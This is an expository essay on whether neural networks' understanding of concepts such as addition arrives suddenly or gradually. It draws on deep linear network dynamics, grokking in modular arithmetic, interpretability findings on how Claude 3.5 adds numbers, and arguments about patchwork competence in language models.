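"Understands" is a vague word, like "bald". Vagueness limits how exactly anyone can date a change, but it doesn't affect how fast the change happens. A man who loses all his hair in a week goes from clearly not bald to clearly bald in that week, although no single hair made the difference. Similarly, it is hard to believe that any single training step could turn a network that doesn't understand addition into one that does, but some people are wrong to conclude from this that understanding must grow gradually.

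The deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues gives a sense of scale. Suppose everyone agrees that a network hasn't grasped a distinction when it is less than 20 per cent learned, and has grasped it when it is more than 80 per cent learned. For a distinction of strength *s*,

time in the borderline range = τ × ln 16 / (2*s*)

With τ and *s* both equal to 1, this is about 1.4 units of time. The unclear cases therefore take up less than 2 per cent of a run of 100 units. If learning had been perfectly even over the whole run, they would take up 60 per cent. People can reasonably call the first pattern sudden and the second gradual without agreeing on exactly when understanding begins.

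The argument works less well when people judge understanding by several things at once. In the modular addition network, the general method starts to form around epoch 1,400, but accuracy on new questions doesn't jump until around epoch 10,000. The period when it is unclear whether the network understands is short if only right answers count, but lasts more than 8,000 epochs if the method behind them counts too.

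### One concept, a domain or a language

The answer also depends on how much of a subject the understanding has to cover. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the language model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by running several mechanisms in parallel. One estimates that the total is about 92, while others work out the last digit. Neither kind can find the total alone, but together they give 95.

A simplified example shows how this could affect a learning curve. The sum of two two-digit numbers can be anything from 20 to 198. Suppose a model is equally likely to guess any total that its mechanisms haven't ruled out, and its estimate of size narrows the possible totals to ten consecutive numbers.

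| What the model can work out | Totals left | Exact answers right | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 179 | 0.6% | 5.2 |
| The last digit | about 18 | about 6% | 2.9 |
| The last digit and the rough size | 1 | 100% | 0 |

If the model learns the last digit first, its score hardly changes until it also learns to estimate the size of the answer, when the score rises sharply. Someone interested in the rule for last digits would say that the model's understanding was complete before this jump, while someone interested in two-digit addition would say that it came with the jump. Freeborn contrasts the small addition network with language models that do arithmetic through a collection of narrow tricks. On this view, there may be no unified understanding of addition even at 100 per cent.

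Freeborn makes a similar point with a sphere built out of flat tiles. A thousand tiles can match the surface closely without capturing the fact that a sphere looks the same from every side. Adding tiles would smoothly reduce the error but bring the structure no closer to representing that symmetry in a general form. By the same reasoning, he argues that adding parameters to a patchwork only gives a larger patchwork. The number of cases such a model gets right would grow steadily without the model getting any closer to a unifying principle.

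Language models combine both kinds of competence. Beckmann and Queloz report an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model got much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. A learning curve for the whole model combines these abilities with thousands of others, which may have developed at different speeds.

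It at least makes sense to ask when a network began to use a particular arithmetic rule. It is much harder to name a principle whose use would amount to understanding English. A person can follow everyday conversation and still be lost in an insurance contract, and nobody expects to find a day on which that person came to understand the language. So understanding of a language could grow gradually even if the learner grasped each word and rule suddenly.
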